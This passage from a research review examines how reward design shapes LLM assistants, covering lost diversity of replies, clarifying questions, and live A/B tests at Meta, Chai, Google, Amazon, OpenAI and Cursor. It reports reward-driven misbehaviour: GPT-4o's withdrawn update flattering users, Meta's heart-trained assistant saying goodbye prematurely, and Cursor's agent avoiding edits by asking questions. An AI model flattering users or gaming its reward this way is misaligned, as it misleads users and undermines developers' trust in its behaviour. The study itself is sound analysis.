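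These results help to explain why other researchers attribute the loss of diversity to a different stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an analysis in which imitation preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, between 40 and 79 per cent of the questions in one test set got replies that all meant the same thing. The two findings could both be correct if the imitation data differed. Examples can also influence a model in very specific ways. In a case the same review describes, researchers traced one model's tendency to write stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

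Training can make stories more alike in meaning even as their wording becomes more varied. On story prompts, the variety of Think's vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a scale that adjusts for length, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues also stopped Think from writing out its reasoning before it answered. This made it less accurate on mathematics and code but did not make its answers more varied. Sampling with more randomness is not an easy remedy either, because *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that it increases incoherence more than novelty.

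This study supports the claim that trained assistants give fewer kinds of reply, but it is weaker evidence that training for task completion is the cause, because much of the narrowing in Olmo 3 came from copying other models. Those models had themselves gone through reward training, so a reward might still be indirectly responsible, but the study does not show whether it was.

### Rewards for checkable answers

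A reward for correct answers should, in theory, do little harm to diversity. Suppose every correct solution gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one gets 0. With *β* = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of each correct solution against each wrong one by about 22,000. But two correct solutions have the same reward, so training doesn't change their odds against each other and keeps the variety among correct solutions.

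In practice, the results were more mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning stage alone reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's. To see how much of the total loss from post-training came from removing errors, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On the mathematics tasks, 57 to 64 per cent of the loss remained, so the models had also narrowed the range of correct solutions. The share remaining was 38 per cent on one coding test and less than 10 per cent on another. It was highest, at 83 per cent, on a test of following instructions about format.

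Theory and practice may differ partly because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without that penalty, every mixture of correct solutions earns the same average reward, and nothing keeps the policy near its original mixture. Solutions that the policy already gives often are sampled more often during training, and training makes them more likely each time they succeed.

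RL-Zero's 93 per cent may reflect how little training changed the model, so it does not necessarily show that checkable rewards are harmless when a developer skips the other stages. RL-Zero's variants solved only 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. Diversity also varied with what the reward checked. Variants trained to follow format instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity, and those trained to write code that passes tests kept 88 per cent.

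The same reasoning applies to trip planning, which has no answer key but can be scored with a rubric. A rubric that checks only the number of days, the opening hours and the budget gives the same score to a tour of monuments and a tour of tile workshops. If the rubric also adds a point for every famous sight, the monument tour scores higher, and training will make the assistant suggest tours like it more often.

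### Models that are more varied than people

Most of these studies measure a model's variety against that of the base model, which includes nonsense and mistakes. Another approach is to compare it with the variety in people's replies. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, find that models' replies can vary either less or more than people's.

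They measure the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, then divide the model's figure by the human figure to get the *collision ratio*. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means they are less varied. In the Lisbon example, two people's preferences match 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Two samples from the policy trained with *β* = 0.1 match 97.7 per cent of the time, so the ratio is 1.88.

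Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. On three large opinion surveys, they asked each model to answer as a member of a particular demographic group. The median ratio was close to 1 for the smaller Qwen model and between 1.61 and 2.92 for the other three. On 2,647 programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of programs instead of looking for exact matches. Both Gemma models wrote less varied programs than human programmers did, while both Qwen models wrote more varied ones.

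When the four models were then trained to imitate the human answers, all of them came within 10 per cent of the human level on the surveys after roughly 3,000 examples, and moved towards it on the programming problems. The smaller Qwen model first got worse, reaching 2.22 on one survey, then recovered. Imitation therefore doesn't inherently make a model's answers less varied, provided that the examples are plentiful and come from the people whose variety the model should match. Examples from two other language models, like those that Think copied, are a poor substitute.

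Some of the extra variety in the models' programs may be wrong answers, because the human programs were all accepted solutions while the models' programs only had to parse as Python. The study did not test reward training, so it does not contradict the formula, but it does rule out the claim that trained models always vary less than people. According to Skobelev and colleagues, earlier work on reward training also had mixed results, with a clear loss of diversity in summaries but no meaningful difference in following instructions.

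### When everyone should get the same answer

If ten travellers ask which day a museum is closed, they should all get the same answer, because different answers would mean that some are wrong. Developers want training to remove this kind of variety, which seems to make up much of the variety lost on coding tests.

Similar replies are useful only if the answer they share is right. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most frequent of 16 replies to each question, the models did worse than with a single reply, because their replies had converged on the misconception. On GSM8K, taking the most frequent answer improved the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Think had less room to improve because it was already far more accurate, but its 16 attempts were also nearly identical, which left little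 chance of correcting a mistake.

In story writing, Think and Instruct both lost 63 per cent of the base model's diversity, yet a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Anyone who wants one story is better off with a trained model. Only someone who reads many of them, such as a teacher whose whole class used the same assistant, would notice the lost diversity. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested questions of value, Think lost even more, 78 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues caution that they can tell from their measures that replies have become more similar, but not which viewpoints have gone.

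A travel itinerary includes facts that should be the same for everyone, such as opening hours, and choices that can vary, such as which neighbourhoods to visit. A single reward for the whole reply scores both together, so training that makes the opening hours more reliable may also make the choice of neighbourhoods more uniform.

All of these experiments hold the prompts fixed, so they don't test whether users' requests become more alike. A traveller who unknowingly gets the same itinerary as thousands of others may stop there if it suits her, or write a longer and more unusual second request if it is too generic. Uniform replies could therefore make requests more or less varied, and finding out which requires records of what users write.

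## Why scoring single replies discourages questions

Reward training can also affect whether an assistant asks a traveller a question before giving her an itinerary. Suppose she writes "Plan three days in Lisbon for my family". She may be travelling with small children or elderly parents, and a good plan for one group would suit the other badly. The assistant can guess, send a plan for each, or ask. The option that training favours depends largely on how much of the conversation counts towards the reward.

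### A bonus for success and a charge for every turn

Developers often trained the older spoken dialogue systems with a large bonus for success and a small charge per turn. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, used this reward for a telephone service that told callers about some 150 restaurants in Cambridge:

reward = 20 × success − number of turns

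Success is 1 if the caller got what they wanted and 0 otherwise. A model estimated success at the end of the call, and the system asked the caller whether the call had succeeded only when the model was unsure. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017) used the same formula and capped conversations at 25 turns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) states the assumption behind the length penalty, that shorter conversations are better.

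A per-turn penalty at this rate still allows plenty of questions. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who send the Lisbon message are travelling with small children. This number and the others in the table are invented, and only the assistant's turns count.

| First move | Success | Turns | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a plan for small children | 60% | 1 | 0.60 × 20 − 1 = 11 |
| Send a plan for each group | 85% | 1 | 0.85 × 20 − 1 = 16 |
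| Ask, then send one plan | 95% | 2 | 0.95 × 20 − 2 = 17 |

Asking raises the success rate by 35 percentage points compared with guessing, which is worth 0.35 × 20 = 7 points of reward. It takes one more turn, so it beats guessing until a turn costs more than 7. Its lead over sending both plans is much smaller, and a charge of more than 2 per turn would reverse it. In general, a question pays for itself if

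(success after asking − success without asking) × 20 > cost of a turn

At the usual cost of 1, a question only has to raise the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points.

### What happens when only the first reply counts

Suppose the developer instead gives the reward right after the first reply. The guess still earns 11 and the pair of plans 16, but the question hasn't produced a plan yet, so it earns 0 × 20 − 1 = −1. Without the penalty per turn, the question would still score lower than the guess, at 0 against 12. The developer is still rewarding task completion, and the question scores lower only because the reward is given before the user can answer and the assistant can write a plan.

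Between these two extremes, developers can use a discount factor *γ*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the reward once for every turn of delay. Asking first then earns

−1 + *γ* × (0.95 × 20 − 1) = −1 + 18*γ*

The question is worth 17 if *γ* = 1, as in the table, and −1 if *γ* = 0. Asking is better than guessing if *γ* is above two thirds. The 2017 benchmark used *γ* = 0.99, which would make the question worth 16.8.

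Human annotators can score a question above zero because they can imagine how the conversation would continue. But an annotator would prefer the question to the guess only if she believed it would lead to a good plan more than 60 per cent of the time, and she has to judge this without seeing the traveller's answer or the plan. And if "family" makes her think of small children, the guess will look completely right to her.

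Training on one decision at a time does not have to discourage questions. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes Microsoft's support bot, which could offer a solution, ask a yes-or-no question, ask the user to choose among several options, or give up. The learning algorithm considered only this one choice. But its main reward was whether the user later said that the problem was solved, however long the conversation took, so a question could receive as much reward as an answer. The developers also recorded clicks on the options but did not optimise for clicks alone. Only questions could produce these clicks, so rewarding clicks would have encouraged the bot to ask even when the request was clear.

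### How often models ask

Shaikh and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and charity fundraising, and had GPT-3.5 write the next message in place of the supporter, teacher or fundraiser. Its messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than the human messages they replaced to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the lessons, teachers asked for clarification in 3.8 per cent of their messages and the model in 0.6 per cent. In the other two settings, people rarely asked for clarification and the model never did.

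To isolate the effect of preference training, the researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first by imitation and then on preferences generated by a language model. As preference training went on, the model's questions and acknowledgements coincided less often with the points where people had used them. This does not necessarily mean it asked fewer questions. In the emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions fell from 20 to 16 per cent of messages, while clarifying questions rose from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent, a change within the margin of error. Results were more consistent in another set of models, trained on human preferences. Their combined rate of follow-up questions, clarifying questions and acknowledgements fell by an average of 7 or 12 per cent, depending on the training method.

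The preference data for Mistral suggest one cause. Questions appeared in 13.8 per cent of the preferred replies and 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. The rejected replies may have been worse for other reasons, but a reward model could still learn to penalise questions. Suppose it learned exactly this gap, so that a reply with a question had odds of 0.75 of being preferred to one without. Under the formula for the trained policy, training with *β* = 0.1 would then multiply the odds of a question by 0.75 to the tenth power, or about one eighteenth.

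Logs of real conversations show a similar shortage of questions. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, found that users of WildChat and Bing Chat made clarifications in 6 per cent of their turns and the assistants in 2 per cent. But the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ, another dataset in the study, also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns. The clearer difference was that models gave more than the user had asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for the human assistants. Scoring first replies could produce this habit, because the pair of plans scores highest when only the first reply counts. Reward models that simply favour longer replies, a fault other researchers have reported, could also produce it.

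Shaikh and colleagues also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave a direct answer 96 per cent of the time when the benchmark called for one. When it called for a question, they asked the right kind only 2.2 per cent of the time.

The models were not necessarily wrong in all the cases outside the 2.2 per cent, because RIFTS selected its requests by predicting how users would respond, not by testing whether a question would have helped. For example, it treats "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, but many people who ask this would be happy with a list of common causes. RIFTS also scores only the first reply, so it gives no credit to an assistant that answers well and then asks a question.

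### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

If annotators undervalue clarifying questions because they can't see how the conversation continues, one solution is to show them. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) designed a way to do this and tested it with simulated annotators. They used short factual questions that people had answered in several ways, often because the wording was ambiguous, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted.

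For every candidate clarifying question, a model simulated each of these users' replies, and the assistant then gave its final answer. The score for either a question or a direct answer was the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted. If three users each mean something different by "football", a direct answer can satisfy only one of them, while a good question can satisfy all three. In a tie, the direct answer won, which discouraged needless questions.

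Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on these preferences and let them choose whether to ask. The table compares their results on 1,960 test questions with those of the same models trained only by imitation. A higher F1 means the answers more closely match the ones users wanted.

| Model | Asked a question, before | Asked a question, after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
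| Llama 2 | 12% | 56% | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 | 40% | 57% | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| Gemma | 43% | 61% | 20.3 | 24.6 |

Counting the later turns therefore made all three models ask more questions and answer somewhat better. But the experiment doesn't directly show that judging single replies makes models stop asking, because it didn't include a model that was free to choose whether to ask and learned from such judgements. Zhang and colleagues present that claim as speculation.

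One experiment compared two groups of models that always ask questions. One group learned which questions to ask from a reward model trained on millions of judgements of single replies, and the other learned from the final answers. The second group's F1 scores were 4 to 6 points higher, so judging single replies is evidently a poor way to tell useful questions from useless ones.

Asking clarifying questions may help less with real users. In the tests, GPT-4 played the user and was told which answer the user wanted. The researchers discarded replies that contained this answer, but GPT-4 could still have given hints. Such hints might explain why asking helped even with questions that had only one accepted answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that clarifying questions help a model find the right answer in general. The models were also not very good at choosing when to ask. When the researchers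 had Llama 2 ask equally often but at random, its F1 was 23.4, less than a point below its score when it chose when to ask.

People find it hard to judge questions even when they compare them directly. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had two raters assess questions that a model might ask while gathering evidence for a task. The raters agreed 88 per cent of the time on whether a question asked for something the request had not mentioned. They agreed only 68 per cent of the time on which of two questions was better, when chance would give about 50. So the researchers did not train on such opinions. They tried eight different questions at the same point, ran each attempt to the end, and mostly preferred the questions that led to the needed evidence soonest.

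### Agents trained on task success

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Developers often reward agents only for the final result, so experiments with them can test whether rewarding completion of the whole task stops a model from asking questions.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, deliberately made requests vague and let the agent question a simulated user who knew the details. On one task, finding the functions in a program that need changing, training on task success alone raised the score from 38.6 to 56.8. The share of sessions that demanded little effort from the user barely changed, from 43.7 to 42.5 per cent. The agent's score for respecting users' preferences about the conversation, such as having all questions asked at the start, fell from 69.1 to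 57.4.

In another version, the researchers rewarded the agent for succeeding and respecting users' wishes, but not for keeping users' effort low. The agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or had to do extra work to answer. When the reward also penalised such questions, the agent still asked more often than before training, but mainly for details the user already had in mind. It asked at least one question on every vague request of this kind, up from half before training, and rarely asked when the request was precise. An agent rewarded for completing tasks can therefore still ask many questions, at least when the simulated user always replies.

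*MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a system trained to search for information and rewarded for its final answer. Between training steps 300 and 400, the share of runs without any search jumped from 0.5 to 100 per cent, while the share of correct answers fell from 26.0 to 21.8 per cent. The system stopped searching even though the reward covered the whole run. Searching differs from questioning a user, but the benefit of both comes later. The paper does not isolate the cause of the change.

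One possible cause is that a single score at the end does not show which step helped. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) makes this point about a reward that subtracts a penalty for each question from the value of the final medical decision. It argues that such a reward may favour an agent that always decides after one question, because this works in common cases.

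Another obstacle is that training can only reward questions the model asks. A common method generates several replies to the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model asks a question in 2 per cent of its replies, only about 15 per cent of groups of eight will contain one. The agent in Sun and colleagues' experiment already asked questions on half of the vague requests, so its training had plenty of them to score. *SpeakRL* (2025) calls it uncertain whether simple rewards for the outcome can teach agents to ask consistently.

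After training, a model can also keep asking questions but ask every user the same ones. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to find out how different users like to have things explained. In one example, eight users with different preferences, including a doctor, an artist and a student, brought the same medical problem. The model asked all of them the same three questions in the same order.

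### When a question costs more than it gains

Users often have good reason to dislike questions. If 97 per cent of people who wrote "my family" had small children with them, even a perfect question could add only 3 percentage points of success, less than the 5 needed to make up for the extra turn. *StateAlign* (2026) uses a different penalty with a similar effect, multiplying the reward for success by 0.8 for every step of delay. In the Lisbon example, asking would score 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and guessing 0.60. But if a guess is right more than 80 per cent of the time, asking cannot score higher.

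Some people will leave when they get a question instead of a plan. In the Lisbon example, this has the same effect as discounting. Asking earns −1 plus 18 times the share of travellers who stay, so it beats guessing only if more than two thirds stay. Training with a simulated user who never leaves does not account for these departures.

The example also assumes that a wrong guess ends the conversation, which is unfair to guessing. Many travellers would write back, "No, it's for my parents". Suppose that a share *s* of those who get the wrong plan do this, and that the second plan works 95 per cent of the time. The expected reward for guessing is then 11 + 7.2*s*, which exceeds the 17 for asking if more than five in six of them reply. Guessing first is sensible when mistakes are obvious and easy to fix. It is riskier when the traveller discovers the problem only on a steep staircase in Alfama,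 or when a coding agent spends an hour solving the wrong problem. Corrections also tend to follow one another. In WildChat, Shaikh and colleagues estimated that the chance of a user's turn signalling a misunderstanding was 12 per cent at the start, rising to 30 per cent if the previous turn had signalled one.

Some questions are unnecessary because the assistant could find the answer itself. In an example from Levy and colleagues, a simulated customer wants to change the size of boots she ordered but has forgotten her order number and email address. An agent that relies on her for these details asks for them sixteen times and never changes the order. The trained agent looks up her account using her name and postcode. Across the retail tasks, training more than doubled the success rate and reduced the number of questions.

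Telling a model to ask more questions is a crude remedy. When Shaikh and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 in the emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 per cent of messages, compared with 28 per cent for people, and the model still often asked them at different points than people did. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that coding agents' performance often levelled off or declined as they asked more questions. A small model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

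Real users sometimes want more questions than they get. Sun and colleagues had 33 people with programming experience fix software problems with one of three agents. The agent trained to ask questions asked them in 98 per cent of sessions, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-5 and the untrained model. Participants found the number of questions about right in 79 per cent of its sessions, and often said that the other two asked too few. Some, though, complained of excessive or generic questions.

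Overall, participants rated the trained agent at 3.75 and GPT-5 at 3.79, although GPT-5 solved 85 per cent of the problems and the trained agent only 71 per cent. Good questions may have made up for some of the failures. But the researchers assigned the tasks, so the ratings don't measure whether participants would choose to return to an assistant that nearly always asks first.

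## Experiments that changed the reward in live assistants

Unlike simulated users and most paid participants, users of a real assistant bring their own requests and leave when they like. Several companies have changed what they reward their assistants for and compared the versions on live users. If a company assigns users to versions at random and changes only the reward, any difference between the groups comes from the reward or from chance. Few of the published cases meet both conditions, and only one tested a reward for anything close to finishing a task.

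### Meta's training on heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI assistant can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the assistant to earn more hearts.

They first trained a reward model on a million examples. Each contained up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message, the reply, and whether the reply got a heart. Hearts are rare, so they raised the share of examples with hearts to 10 per cent. The reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the number of hearts in live tests of ten earlier versions. The model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

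The researchers then trained three versions of Llama 3, Meta's language model, that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to hearts. The reward for all three also included a helpfulness score learned from annotators' comparisons (weight 0.7) and a safety score (weight 0.3). Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
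|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate version's increase is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 per cent. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though many prompts can come from one user.

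Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent. These percentages mean little because the helpfulness model was trained using the Bradley–Terry model, in which only differences between scores matter. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which under Bradley–Terry means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56 per cent of the time.

The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both trained versions ended about half as many replies with a question.

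### Why hearts taught the assistant to say goodbye

Users of Meta AI often gave a heart to the assistant's last message as they closed a conversation, even when the help they valued had come earlier. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. For example, a traveller might spend six turns working out an itinerary, write "Perfect, thank you!" and give a heart to the reply, "Enjoy Lisbon! Bye!" Her heart is then credited to the farewell instead of the messages that helped her plan the trip.

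The reward model could see the earlier turns, so it could have learned that users like a farewell only when they have finished. But the original assistant rarely said goodbye, so the data probably contained few unwelcome farewells. A missing heart was also weak evidence of a bad reply, because nearly all good replies lacked one too. When the policy then produced a farewell in the middle of a conversation, the reward model could score that highly too.

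The hearts reward scored each reply separately, so it did not penalize the policy for ending a conversation too soon, before the user could ask a follow-up question. The aggressive version began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time.

Even so, fewer than 3 per cent of the aggressive version's replies contained "bye". The drop in questions affected more conversations, but Han and colleagues counted any question at the end of a reply, including "How can I help you further?", which few users would miss. Other questions invited the user to talk. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. The baseline ended its reply with "What's on your mind?", while the trained version offered a list of resources.

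The published results don't include how long conversations lasted, whether users got what they came for, or whether they returned. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of returning. The aggressive version raised the share by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, that would increase the odds by about 0.02 per cent.

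### Rewarding conversations that continue

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on what Chai's users did after a chatbot replied. One model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would keep the reply instead of generating a new one, and a third whether the user would do both.

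The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the reward model picked the one to show. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot, which limits how much the reward model could change the replies users saw. If the chatbot ends 10 per cent of its replies with a question, at least one of four replies will do so 34 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). A reward model that always favoured questions could therefore raise the share to 34 per cent at most. With 16 replies, the limit would be 81 per cent.

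Irvine and colleagues compared separate groups of new users for 30 days. Each group used an assistant with one of the reward models or none. The table shows the changes relative to the group without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Messages per conversation | Replies users regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
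| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward for continuing produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in users who returned, possibly because it counted a reply as a success if the user sent at least two more messages, even if these were complaints. Each figure for returning users has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the first row's lower figure.

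In shorter tests, the gain in conversation length grew with the amount of training data, reaching about 50 per cent as the number of examples rose from 62,000 to 24 million. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings, the maximum, left conversation length almost unchanged (+1.2 per cent, within the margin of error), while one that predicted ratings of at least three stars increased it by 10 per cent. Since 84 per cent of ratings were four stars, avoiding bad replies evidently mattered more than finding perfect ones.

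The paper reports one result as "a further X% improvement", with the number never filled in. It also gives only relative changes in how many users return. If 5 per cent of the control group were still active on day 30, a 30 per cent increase would raise that to 6.5 per cent. The most important limitation is that Chai's users came for entertainment and may want longer conversations, whereas someone who needs a train time would rather have a short one.

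### Google Assistant and the value of later turns

A reward can lengthen conversations even if it doesn't measure length. Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, using a part of the voice assistant Google Assistant that talks about animals. A user might ask what a lion sounds like, and the assistant would play the sound and offer a fact, a quiz or another animal.

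For each reply, the assistant chose from a set of candidate sentences. About a dozen raters had held 20,000 conversations with an earlier version and scored each sentence from −3 to 7. The control version chose the sentence with the highest predicted score. The experimental versions used reinforcement learning to maximise the sum of scores over the rest of the conversation, discounting later scores by a factor *γ*.

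Most sentences that fit the conversation earn positive scores, so adding up the scores rewards longer conversations. Suppose a fact scores 6 but ends the conversation, while a question scores 1 but leads to a fact that scores 6. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.95, the question is worth 1 + 0.95 × 6 = 6.7, which is more than the 6 for stating the fact immediately, but with *γ* = 0.8 it is worth 5.8, which is less.

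In December 2021 and January 2022, Google randomly assigned users to the control version or to one of eight experimental versions. Cohen and colleagues chose different discount factors mainly to keep training stable, but the results line up with them:

| Discount factor | Number of versions | Change in conversation length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | +23% and +30% |
| 0.9 | 5 | +4% to +19% |
| 0.8 | 1 | −0.7% |

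The versions also differed in their learning methods, so the discount factor may not explain the whole pattern. Still, the comparison is rare evidence from live users that counting more of the conversation in the reward changes how an assistant behaves.

The most successful version ended 20 per cent more of its turns with a question than the control version and drew on 26 per cent more sources of content per conversation. Explicit praise, such as "wonderful", rose by 32 per cent, and complaints, such as "shut up", fell by 18 per cent. Uncooperative answers to the assistant's questions rose by 112 per cent, and cooperative ones by only 8 per cent. If every answer was one or the other, the share of suggestions that users accepted fell from roughly nine in ten to about eight in ten. Cohen and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off, because a user who turns down one animal often goes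 on to choose another.

Questions like "Which animal do you want to hear about next?" keep the conversation going. A clarifying question, such as asking a traveller who is in her family, instead helps the assistant do what she has already asked. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a reward for later turns can add variety and questions, but not that these questions help users complete tasks.

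Before the live test, raters talked to each version and scored the whole conversation. They gave the lowest score, 5.17, to the version that later lengthened live users' conversations most, which Google deployed. They gave the highest score, 6.53, to the version with *γ* = 0.8. With live users, that version had slightly shorter conversations than the control and 27 per cent more complaints. Cohen and colleagues suggest that raters judge each reply as it comes, while users respond to where the conversation goes. They also note that the ratings varied widely.

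### More conversation without a new reward

Amazon lengthened conversations with a voice assistant by adding facts about cooking. In *Leveraging Interesting Facts to Enhance User Engagement with Conversational Interfaces*, Vedula, Castellucci and colleagues (2024) gave the assistant, which guides people through recipes, 1,379 facts, such as that pumpkin spice contains no pumpkin, and rules for when to offer them. The comparison did not involve the rewards used to train the assistant.

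The A/B test ran for six weeks, and the analysis covered 300 conversations without facts and 150 with them. Conversations with facts were 37 per cent longer, and users rated them 40 per cent higher. Some of the extra length came from questions about the facts. While someone was cooking, the assistant asked permission before giving a fact, and it asked once whether the user had liked the fact. These questions can't explain the higher ratings. However, outside judges who reviewed 50 conversations thought that 22 per cent of the turns with facts might bore, frustrate or distract the user.

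Task completion and the number of repeat users each rose by 5 per cent, but the sample is too small to draw strong conclusions from these increases. If about half of users finish a recipe, chance alone would typically produce a difference of around 5 percentage points between groups of 150 and 300.

The result is still relevant because the user has to do the cooking to complete a recipe, and a pleasant digression may help someone get through a long task. When the assistant does the work, such as planning an itinerary, a digression only delays the answer.

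### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to the reward.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. For example, suppose a frank reply beats a flattering one by 2 points on the main reward but loses by 3 points on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the frank reply wins only if 2(1 − *w*) > 3*w*, or *w* < 0.4. A developer who raises *w* gradually may see little change in which reply wins until *w* reaches 0.4.

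OpenAI's update is weaker evidence about rewards than Meta's experiment because it also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. OpenAI has not published a comparison in which only the ratings differ. It calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no numbers.

Before the release, OpenAI A/B tested the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and their patterns of use. The results were good, but some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users seemed to like it. If users rate flattering replies more highly, a test based on their ratings will not expose the flattery that training on those ratings produced.

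In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring how often people return would not be enough by itself, since The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation reports that daily and weekly return rates had already become key measures of success for ChatGPT.

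### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent called Composer, comes closest to rewarding completed tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company collects users' responses to the current model, turns them into rewards, retrains the model and checks it on standard tests. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The company had already used live training for its autocomplete feature, which handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain).

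In A/B tests, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Response time also fell by 10.3 per cent, which could account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. At Chai, an artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent. An edit may stay in the code because it is good or because nobody checked it, so the higher retention rate doesn't show whether users were reviewing less.

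Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. Composer unexpectedly learned to ask for clarification when an edit was risky, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Suppose, for example, that a good edit earns 1, a bad edit loses 1 and a question earns 0. An agent with a 40 per cent chance of making a good edit has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 if it tries, so it does better to ask. If the answer doesn't raise its chances above 50 per cent, it does better to ask again.

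The number of edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues say they want Composer to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, but they don't explain the new reward or report how often it did so before and after the change.

This is the opposite of the Lisbon example, where a wrong guess scored the same as having no plan, and a question scored lower than a guess if only the first reply counted. At Cursor, a failed attempt could score lower than not trying, so asking questions became a way to avoid failure. A reward for completing tasks can therefore produce too few questions or too many, depending on how it scores failed attempts and replies that attempt nothing.

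### Completion, approval and length

Sorted by what they rewarded, the cases look like this:

| Case | What earned reward | Reported effect on the conversation | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Completion, judged partly by edits | More questions and fewer edits, until Cursor changed the reward | Not stated |
| Meta | Approval, through hearts, plus annotators' judgements | Half as many closing questions, more farewells | Not stated |
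| OpenAI | Approval, through thumbs, among other signals | More flattery | Withdrawal began after three days |
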